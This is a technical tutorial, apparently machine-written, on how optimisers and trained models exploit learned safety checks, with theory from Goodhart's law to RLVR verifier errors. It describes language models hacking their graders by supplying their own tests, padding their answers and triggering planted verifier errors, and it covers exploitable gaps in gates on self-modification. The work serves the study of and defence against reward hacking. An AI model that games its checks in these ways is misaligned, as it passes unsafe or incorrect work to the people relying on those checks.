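# Optimising against learned safety checks: how the checks are exploited, and how much exact verification to buy

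## What a learned safety check is, and what it means to exploit one

A learned safety check is a machine-learning model that predicts whether something is acceptable, such as an engineering design, a chatbot's answer or a change to a control program. People build these models when the real test is too slow or expensive to run every time. They train the model on human labels or on cases where someone did run the real test, and it can then assess new cases quickly and cheaply. Its predictions may nearly always be right on ordinary cases. They are less reliable when a search procedure has to find something the model accepts, because the search returns whichever accepted case scores best rather than an ordinary one, and the model accepts some cases wrongly.

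The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### The set-up

Write $x$ for the thing to choose, which may be a set of pipe sizes, a piece of text or a new set of network weights. An objective $f(x)$ measures how good it is. A constraint function $h(x)$ measures how far it oversteps some limit, so that $x$ is acceptable when $h(x) \le 0$. The problem is

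$$\max_x \; f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \le 0 .$$

The exact check evaluates $h$, for example through a full simulation, a complete test suite or a careful human review. A learned check $\hat h$ replaces it, and the optimiser solves the same problem with the condition $\hat h(x) \le 0$. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) set up engineering problems this way in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, except that they minimise a cost instead of maximising an objective as in the formula above.

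Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, give two reasons for the substitution. Sometimes there is data but no known formula that links the decision to its consequence. In other cases a formula exists but a solver cannot easily handle it, so engineers evaluate it at many points and train a network on the results.

Here, the "exact" evaluation is the one used as the standard for judging whether the learned check is right or wrong. It can still be wrong, since a hydraulic simulator is only a model of real pipes and two human reviewers can disagree.

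### Four cases

Thind and colleagues use the Hanoi water network as one of their test problems. Every junction must have a minimum pressure, and the exact check is a hydraulic simulation. While the optimiser searches for a low-cost design, it uses a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the simulator. Engineers typically train a surrogate once and reuse it as prices and demands change, because simulating every new decision would be too slow. A design can pass the surrogate and still leave a junction short of pressure. Some constraints have no simulator. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, mention the toxicity of a chemotherapy regimen and the palatability of a diet, which a planner can learn only from past outcomes.

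The second case comes from language-model training. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness. A network called the cost model was trained on these judgements to give each new answer a number, positive for harmful and negative for harmless. The exact check is human judgement, but people cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training.

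In the third case, the check run on every response is not learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, train a language model to write programs, and a grader runs tests on the code. In one of their environments, the grader also runs a test function supplied in the response, so a response can pass on its own tests. The exact check is the problem's full test suite, which is too resource-intensive to run on every response. Correct responses pass both checks, hacks pass the grader's check but fail the full suite, and failures fail the grader's check.

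The last case is a gate on the changes that a system repeatedly proposes to its own parameters. A classifier reads a few features of each proposed change and admits or blocks it. The exact check would be exhaustive simulation or a formal proof. Scrivens (2026) analyses this case mathematically in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, and a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tests such gates in simulated control tasks.

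### Errors, and what an average hides

An accepted error is an item that passes the learned check but fails the exact one. A rejected error is an acceptable item that the learned check rejects. Both come from the gap between the two functions, $h(x) - \hat h(x)$. When the gap is positive, the learned check is too lenient and its error is optimistic; when the gap is negative, the error is pessimistic. An optimistic error does not always change the verdict. If $\hat h(x) = -1$ and $h(x) = -0.2$, the check overstates how safe the design is but is still right to accept it. If $\hat h(x) = -0.1$ and $h(x) = 0.3$, the check accepts an unacceptable design. Engineers therefore often add a margin $q$ and require $\hat h(x) + q \le 0$. This prevents optimistic errors of up to size $q$ from letting unacceptable designs through, but it also rejects more good designs.

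Many checks return a score, where higher is better, instead of a yes or no. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) call such a check optimistic where its score is above the true one. They also measure its selection error, which is how often it gives the worse of two items the higher score when the items differ in true quality. A tie counts as half an error, so a check that gives everything the same score has a selection error of 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

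Real checks err in both directions. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, report that the cost model from Safe RLHF gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to an answer telling a novelist that a character cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. They attribute this to trigger words and argue that a harmful answer that avoids those words can pass the check. They are promoting a rival cost model, so their choice of examples calls for some caution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that when a check wrongly rejects some correct answers, training can lower the total share of correct answers. This happens if the share of correct answers that the check rejects falls faster than the share of correct answers that it accepts rises.

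A made-up example shows why the usual measures of accuracy are not enough to determine the risk. A check screens 10,000 candidates, 5% of which are unsafe. It accepts 95% of the safe candidates and 2% of the unsafe ones.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 9,035 | 965 | 10,000 |

The check classifies 9,515 candidates correctly, about 95%. Its hacked share, the fraction of accepted items that are unsafe, is 10 in 9,035, or about 0.11%. Picking accepted items at random would therefore turn up an unsafe one about once in 900 picks.

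If an optimiser ranks the accepted items by the objective and takes the top ten, the number of unsafe items it takes depends on where the accepted errors fall in the ranking. If the ranking has nothing to do with safety, the chance that at least one of the ten is unsafe is about 1.1%. If the accepted errors are spread randomly through the best hundred, the top ten contains one on average, which is ninety times the background rate. If the accepted errors are the ten highest scorers, the optimiser takes only unsafe items. The check and every entry in the table are the same in all three cases. Improving the check may not help much either. If it accepts only five errors instead of ten, but those five score highest, an optimiser that returns a single item still returns an unsafe one.

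The worst version is less contrived than it looks. Many limits exist because there is a benefit to breaking them. For example, thinner pipes are cheaper but deliver less pressure. A design that breaks the pressure limit but passes the check keeps the saving, so designs that the check wrongly accepts tend to rank high. The formal results on selection make this tendency precise.

The main quantity to measure is therefore the selected risk, the probability that the item the optimiser returns violates the true constraint. Thind and colleagues define this probability over a random draw of objectives. In two simulated chemical plants, they added a margin to the predictions so that they would cover the true constraint value at about 90% of randomly drawn operating points, but coverage fell as low as 17% at the points the optimiser returned.

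### Constraint, penalty, filter

How much optimisation pressure a check faces depends on how it enters the problem. When the check is a hard constraint, the trained model becomes part of the solver's equations. A decision tree, for instance, splits the space of decisions into regions and predicts for each the average outcome of the training examples there. Maragno and colleagues have the solver choose among the regions whose prediction meets the limit. The solver may then settle on any point in such a region, including a corner with no training examples. Fang and Serra point out that training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the network's parameters, whereas the solver holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. This explains much of the danger, because the solver's search can exploit any quirk of the trained function. One common defence is a trust region, which keeps the search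 near the check's training data.

The second use, as a penalty, is typical of reinforcement learning and requires some terms from that field. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. When the learner is a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is the text it writes. A rollout is one sampled run of the policy, such as one complete answer. The reward is the number assigned to a rollout, and training shifts the policy towards rollouts with higher rewards. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually its starting point. It is the average, over answers sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*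 (Lambert, 2025) explains that training needs a restraint on this movement because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and a policy can over-optimise it. A fixed limit on the KL divergence is called a divergence budget.

With $r$ for the reward, $\hat c$ for the cost model's score, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the constrained objective, in slightly different symbols, as

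$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\hat c] \le \tau ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the restraint and $\tau$ the tolerated average cost. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the constraint into a price:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[\hat c] - \tau) .$$

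Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it if the average cost exceeds $\tau$ and lowering it if the cost falls below. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to score as harmless, then relaxed this to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee the stricter condition. Under an average limit, very harmless answers can offset a few harmful ones. The multiplier also responds only to $\hat c$, not to true harm, so a policy that drifts towards accepted errors lowers both its measured cost and the penalty on further drift. Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit, and prove that a large enough penalty keeps the violation, as measured by the learned cost, within any chosen tolerance.

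Many recent experiments train with group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of answers, and training reinforces each answer by how far its reward exceeds the group's mean. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes this advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

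In the programming environment of Li and colleagues, an answer that passes earns a reward of 3.5, and a well-formed answer that fails earns 0.5. Suppose four answers in a group of sixteen pass and the rest are well-formed failures. The mean reward is 1.25, so each pass is 2.25 above the mean and each failure is 0.75 below it. These values are the same whether the four passes are correct programs or hacks, so training reinforces hacks as strongly as it reinforces correct programs.

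The simplest arrangement is a filter, which accepts or rejects each candidate. The performance of the gate in Scrivens is described by its false acceptance rate, the share of unsafe proposals it admits (2% in the table above), and its true positive rate, the share of safe proposals it admits (95%). If the candidates were not tuned to the filter, the hacked share stays near its background level. Once a system generates many candidates and keeps the best of those that pass, the filter is under the same pressure as a hard constraint.

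### Exploitation, chance and intent

Exploitation is optimisation that raises the objective, or the check's own score, by moving towards cases the check wrongly accepts. The ten accepted errors in the table existed before any optimisation, so they are not exploitation in themselves. The sign of exploitation is a hacked share that rises as optimisation proceeds.

Random error need not produce that climb. If the check makes a fresh mistake each time, regardless of the item, no kind of item scores higher than it should for long, so the policy has nothing to exploit. A policy can exploit an error that repeats, provided it can find outputs that trigger the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, describes arithmetic tasks in which experimenters planted errors that made the verifier accept wrong answers when a trigger appeared. With "python" as the trigger,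 the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a planted error that fired only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

A check with a lower error rate can be easier to exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues had a model explain the decisions of access-control rules, where a program can compute the true quality of every explanation. One of their degraded checks, which randomly flips each feature's cited status 30% of the time, has a selection error of 0.308. Another, a hand-written rule that tests only whether the cited reasons suffice for the decision, has a lower error of 0.208. But the hand-written rule is the one a model can learn to exploit, because adding reasons never makes a sufficient explanation insufficient, and the models they trained against it did pad their answers.

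Exploiting a check does not require intent. A pipe optimiser that returns a design at the edge of the accepted region is only doing arithmetic, but the water pressure is still too low. Arunkumar and colleagues likewise define reward hacking by outcomes alone, as the trained reward rising while the true objective falls. A language model that supplies its own tests looks more like a cheat, and it is fair to ask whether anything resembling a purpose lies behind its behaviour, but the answer does not change how many errors the check accepts.

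Two practical questions remain. The first is how bad exploitation gets, in theory and in measured cases, as optimisation grows stronger. The second is how many exact checks are worth running when the verification budget covers only a fraction of the items. An audit, meaning one exact check of an item that the learned check has accepted, can be very useful or almost useless depending on which item it checks. In the worst version of the example, auditing the ten items that the optimiser returned exposes the failure at once, while ten audits of randomly chosen accepted items would miss it about 99 times in 100.

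## Theory of selection: why the optimum falls where the check is wrong

An optimiser scores many candidates and keeps the best. Every score contains some error, and a candidate whose error raises its score is more likely to win. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the scoring method has no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, written for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

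### The optimizer's curse

The proof takes one line. Let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and an estimate $\hat\mu_i$ that is right on average. Call the truly best option $b$ and the option with the highest estimate $w$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_b] = \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_w].$$

The first step holds because $w$ has the highest estimate, and the last because no option is better than $b$. The difference between the first and last terms is the expected disappointment.

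When an analyst picks the option with the highest estimate from three equally good ones, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), in which Smith and Winkler reported that a simulation error had made the overestimates in their original paper much too small (0.22 instead of 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart).

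An optimiser usually has far more than three candidates. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. The best of 1,000 candidates then has an expected score of about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, about 2.3. With a million candidates the winning score is about 6.9, of which 3.4 is error. More generally, the share of the winning score that comes from error is

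$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_q$ are the standard deviations of error and quality.

In this model, a longer search still finds better candidates. Only the forecast is wrong, and Smith and Winkler correct it with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards a typical value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a paper published the year after Smith and Winkler's that also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the example above, the correction halves every score. The ranking stays the same, but the pass mark has to change. If a candidate needs a true quality of 3 to be acceptable, it should need a score of 6 to pass.

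The normal model is simple, but it may still describe real systems. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that optimising language models against learned rewards behaves much like choosing among normal random variables using noisy information.

A constraint works slightly differently, because the optimiser maximises an objective among the accepted candidates and has no use for the check's score beyond acceptance. The curse can still appear, and in a worse form. Write $s = h - \hat h$ for the residual, the amount by which the learned check understates the true constraint value. Suppose that breaking the limit pays, and take the simplest case, in which the objective is $h$ itself. The optimiser then solves

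$$\max_x \; \hat h(x) + s(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat h(x) \le 0 .$$

The constraint caps the first term at zero. Once the search reaches that cap, it can gain only by finding a larger $s$, so it selects for the check's most optimistic error.

### Errors with heavier tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but less rare under a heavy-tailed one, where the probability of an error exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. A single extreme error can then add more to the score than any plausible amount of quality.

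The result is different if quality is still normally distributed but the errors follow a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. The top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 then typically scores about 27, but its true quality averages only about 0.12. With a million candidates, the top score is typically around 850 and the true quality averages about 0.004, which is hardly better than picking at random. Beyond a certain point, searching through more candidates lowers the true quality of the one selected.

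Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. Let $V$ be true quality and $X$ an independent error. If $X$ is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid X + V \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V] .$$

As the required score rises without limit, the average quality of the candidates that meet it therefore falls back to the average of all candidates. If instead the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those that meet it grows without bound.

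Limiting how far a policy moves does not solve the problem. Suppose a policy gives an output with a score of $t$ a small fraction $\alpha$ of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. If the starting policy exceeded $t$ with probability $q$, the change adds roughly $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$ of KL divergence. If $\alpha = c/t$, the average score rises by about $c$ however large $t$ is. With an exponential tail, $q = e^{-t}$ and the divergence stays near $c$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to show that some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If true quality has a light tail, these policies end up no better than the starting policy. Training need not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it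 more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of two open-source reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except in one ambiguous case with random tokens. They then searched directly for high-scoring sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they concern the whole score rather than its error. The proofs that light tails are harmless also assume that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice.

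A bounded score cannot have a heavy tail, so a pass-or-fail check avoids this failure, but it can still accept bad items. In the example that follows, no error is larger than 1, yet the optimiser can be made to return an unacceptable point arbitrarily often.

### Exact coverage, arbitrary risk

Conformal prediction is a popular way to choose the margin for a learned constraint. In the split version, an engineer sets aside $m$ calibration points not used in training, runs the exact check on each and computes the residuals. To cover a fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases, the engineer takes the $k$-th smallest residual as the margin $\hat q$, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$ rounded up. With 99 calibration points and 90% coverage, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest residual.

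The method guarantees that a new random point $X$ from the same distribution satisfies

$$\Pr\big(h(X) \le \hat h(X) + \hat q\,\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

If the new point is exchangeable with the calibration points, meaning that their order carries no information, its residual is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ residuals, however good or bad the model is.

The returned decision is not exchangeable with the calibration points. Thind and colleagues write it as $x^\star(c)$, the point that minimises a cost $c$ subject to $\hat h(x) + \hat q \le 0$. If $Q$ is the distribution of costs, the selected risk is

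$$R = \Pr_{c \sim Q}\big(h(x^\star(c)) > 0\big) .$$

Their first theorem shows that coverage places no limit on this number. The proof is an example on the unit square, with points $(u,v)$ and calibration data spread evenly over it. The true constraint and the surrogate are

$$h(u,v) = u + v - 1, \qquad \hat h(u,v) = v - 1 .$$

The surrogate does not depend on $u$, so the residual equals $u$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.8 covers every point with $u \le 0.8$, which is the intended 80% of the square. With this margin, the check accepts every point with $v \le 0.2$.

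The optimiser minimises $\beta u - v$, where the sign of $\beta$ varies from one objective to the next. Every objective rewards a larger $v$, so the solver always goes up to the line $v = 0.2$. It then slides along the line to a corner:

| Sign of $\beta$ | Returned point | True constraint value | Verdict of the exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $(0,\ 0.2)$ | $-0.8$ | Acceptable |
| Negative | $(1,\ 0.2)$ | $0.2$ | Unacceptable |

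The selected risk is therefore the probability that $\beta$ is negative. This can be any number from 0 to 1, and the calibration data contain no information about it. Random points look much safer because the check wrongly accepts only a small triangle, which covers 2% of the square, or 10% of the accepted region. But if every objective has a negative $\beta$, all of the returned decisions are in that triangle.

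A larger margin makes violations smaller but not less frequent. At the bad corner the true constraint value is $1 - \hat q$, and $\hat q$ is below 1 with probability one because it is one of the calibration residuals. Asking for 99% coverage therefore still leaves the corner unacceptable, but the violation is about 0.01 instead of 0.2, so the theorem is less worrying for an engineer who can tolerate small violations. Thind and colleagues show that the result also holds for a surrogate that does not always err on the lenient side, the unbiased $v - \tfrac12$, which is the best least-squares fit that uses $v$ alone.

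The theorem is an existence proof, based on a problem where the surrogate omits a variable that matters and every objective favours an extreme value of that variable. It shows that no formula can turn a coverage level into a limit on selected risk that holds for all problems, but it does not show that typical problems are this bad. The selected risk can also be lower than the coverage level suggests, since the probability of a negative $\beta$ can be zero.

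*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) appears to prove the opposite. It puts a conformal interval around each prediction, requires the solver to keep the whole interval inside the acceptable range, and proves that a solution is truly feasible with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The results differ because this proof assumes that, given a point's true feasibility, whether the check accepts the point is independent of whether the interval contains the true value.

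Ovalle and colleagues state this independence for points that are truly feasible. It could hardly hold for infeasible ones. If the check accepts a point and the interval contains the true value, the point is feasible, so an infeasible point cannot meet both conditions. The two events could therefore be independent only if the check accepted no infeasible points, in which case the problem would not arise. In the unit square, every accepted error has $u > 0.8$, which is exactly where the margin fails.

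Their calibration still controls coverage separately for feasible and infeasible points, so the check's false acceptance rate on randomly drawn infeasible points is at most $\alpha$. But the optimiser can return one of the infeasible points that the check accepts.

### Why reweighting the calibration data cannot help

When calibration data come from the wrong distribution, statisticians often reweight them. If returned decisions fall in some region three times as often as calibration points do, each calibration point there counts three times. In 2022, Clara Fannjiang and co-authors extended the idea to biomolecular design, where a model's own predictions determine which molecules get tested. The weights are ratios of probabilities, so the method needs calibration points wherever the returned decisions may fall.

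Proposition 2 of Thind and colleagues shows that this requirement fails for a typical constrained optimum. The result has three assumptions:

- The residual at a random calibration point has a continuous distribution.
- Any further correction to the margin does not depend on the calibration sample.
- The learned constraint is active at the returned decision, meaning that $\hat h(x) + \hat q$, plus any correction, is exactly zero there.

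All returned decisions then lie on the boundary of the accepted region, where a random point lands with probability zero. In the unit square, the boundary is the line $v = 0.2$, which has no area. Reweighting points off the line cannot produce a sample of points on it.

The proof must rule out a boundary with positive area, which would occur if the learned model were constant over a whole region and the margin equalled that constant. At most countably many values can each be taken on a region of positive probability. The margin is one of the calibration residuals, which have a continuous distribution, so with probability one it equals none of those values.

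If the constraint is active for any positive fraction of objectives, however small, the ratio does not exist for that fraction. Thind and colleagues found the constraint active at about two thirds of returned decisions in their two simulated chemical plants.

The proposition does not cover an optimiser that picks from a limited number of random candidates. Here ordinary accuracy does give some protection. Suppose the optimiser draws $n$ items at random from those the check accepts and returns the one with the best objective value. It can return an accepted error only if at least one of the $n$ is an accepted error, so

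$$\text{selected risk} \;\le\; n \times \text{hacked share} .$$

For the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, the bound is about 1.1% with ten draws, whatever the objective. After about 900 draws it passes 100% and is uninformative. A solver that searches a continuous space is far beyond that point, so it has to be calibrated on the decisions it returns, as Thind and colleagues go on to do.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

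So far the check has decided which points to accept. In reinforcement learning it often supplies the reward itself, and then one can ask whether any imperfect reward is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi') ,$$

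where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. Moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it may score two plans equally when one is better, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

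This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 under the second proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the worse policy now scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all policies are available, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be constant. The only other exception is a constant true reward, in which case there is nothing to lose. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a direction in the space of these frequencies in which expected reward rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward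 differ even slightly, and the policy can move a little in every direction, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

The result also holds when we consider only good policies, meaning those whose proxy reward is within some fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It can fail only for a set in which no policy can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set, such as a finite list. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

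A learned reward will almost never match the true one exactly, so nearly all learned rewards are hackable by this definition. But the definition is very strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would reach and differences too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts essentially the same definition and proves that its repaired rewards avoid reward hacking in this sense.

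The two definitions classify the best-of-1,000 example with normal errors differently. The score is sometimes higher for the worse of two candidates, so it fails the strict test. But the selected candidate is far better than an average one, so no hacking has occurred under the weaker definition.

### The geometry of divergence, and stopping early

The same geometry explains why true reward often rises at first and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) again describes each policy by its action frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training by steepest ascent first moves straight through the interior in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face,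 and the new direction may lower the true reward.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose training can change an answer's correctness $y$ by at most 1 and its padding $x$ by at most 3, both measured from the starting policy. The learned reward is $x + y$, and the true reward is $y - x/2$. The angle between their gradients is about 72 degrees.

| Stage | Padding $x$ | Correctness $y$ | Learned reward | True reward |
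|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| End of training | 3 | 1 | 4 | $-0.5$ |

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping at the turn. It needs an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. At each step, it compares the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance with a threshold:

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert .$$

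Here $\eta_i$ is the list of action frequencies at step $i$, and $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's reward vector, restricted to directions in which policies can differ. Training stops as soon as the inequality holds, because further training would lower some true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy. In the example, the threshold is about 1.34. The gain is 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true reward is highest.

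The rule is the best possible in the worst case, provided that the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent. If the gain does not keep shrinking, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still prevents a fall in true reward. Underestimating the angle between the rewards is more serious. Someone who believed that they were at most 40 degrees apart would use a threshold of 0.91 and train to the end, finishing with a true reward of $-0.5$. Stopping early can also sacrifice reward. If the learned reward had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have given up half of the attainable reward.

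Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems. Their proxies were mixtures of two randomly drawn reward functions rather than trained models. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation increased. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% rate is specific to these environments and proxies, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from a learned safety check.

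### What theory leaves to measurement

Each of these results depends on something that the check's ordinary accuracy does not measure. The unit square result depends on the share of objectives that push towards the bad corner, the stopping rule on the angle between the two rewards, and the extreme selection result on the tail of the error and how the error is related to true quality.

Objectives may push the optimiser towards regions where the check is accurate or too strict, and then even a crude check leads to acceptable decisions. They may also push it towards savings that exist only because the design breaks the limit. To find out how often objectives lead the optimiser to the check's errors, someone has to sample objectives like those the system will face, run the optimiser on them and apply the exact check to the results. Estimating the angle between two rewards also requires evidence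 from outside the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using an expensive evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

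## Theory of repeated use: training and gating with the same imperfect check

Most systems use a check many times. A training run applies it to every batch of answers, and each new batch comes from a policy that the check's earlier results have changed. A gate on updates applies it to each proposed update for as long as the system runs. With repeated use, training can shift a policy towards the check's errors, and a gate will probably let an unsafe update through eventually, even if the proposals are purely random.

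### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin analyse the training problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automated check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The check usually compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on code, but the mathematics applies to any fixed pass-or-fail check, including a learned one.

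Every answer belongs to one of three groups: correct answers $G$, accepted errors $H$ and rejected answers $N$. The policy produces them with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. Moya and colleagues assume that the check accepts every correct answer. The acceptance rate is then $p = p_G + p_H$, and the hacked share is $q = p_H/p$. Every accepted answer earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is $p$.

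They model training as gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient ascent in which the parameters always move in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The acceptance rate can then never fall. Correctness is $p_G = p(1-q)$, and the product rule gives its rate of change, with a dot for change over time:

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p \;-\; p\,\dot q .$$

The first term is the correctness gained as more answers pass. The second is the correctness lost as the accepted answers shift towards errors. Proposition 3.1 states that a run contains a stretch in which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

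$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p .$$

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the hacked share starts at 30%, so 42% of all answers are initially correct. If the hacked share rises to 35%, correctness still improves, to 45.5%. If it rises to 40%, correctness is unchanged, and if it rises to 45%, correctness falls to 38.5%. The reward rises by ten points in each case, so the reward alone doesn't show whether correctness improved.

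### Two drivers of the hacked share

A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects the others. For each group $S$, let $\bar s_S = \nabla_\theta \log \Pr(S)$, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that group's log-probability fastest. The log odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$ rise exactly when the hacked share does. If $g$ is the gradient of the acceptance rate, gradient flow gives

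$$\dot z = (\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top g, \qquad g = p(1-p)\big[(1-q)\,\bar s_G + q\,\bar s_H - \bar s_N\big].$$

Write $d = \bar s_H - \bar s_G$ for the difference between the directions for accepted errors and for correct answers. Substituting the second formula into the first then yields Proposition 3.2:

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\,d^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert d\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the correctness-to-hack leakage, and the second is the hack bias. The hacked share grows when their sum is positive.

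Hack bias is never negative. Accepted errors make up a share $q$ of the answers that training reinforces, so they contribute that share of the parameter update. As they become more common, their share of the update grows, which can make them more common still.

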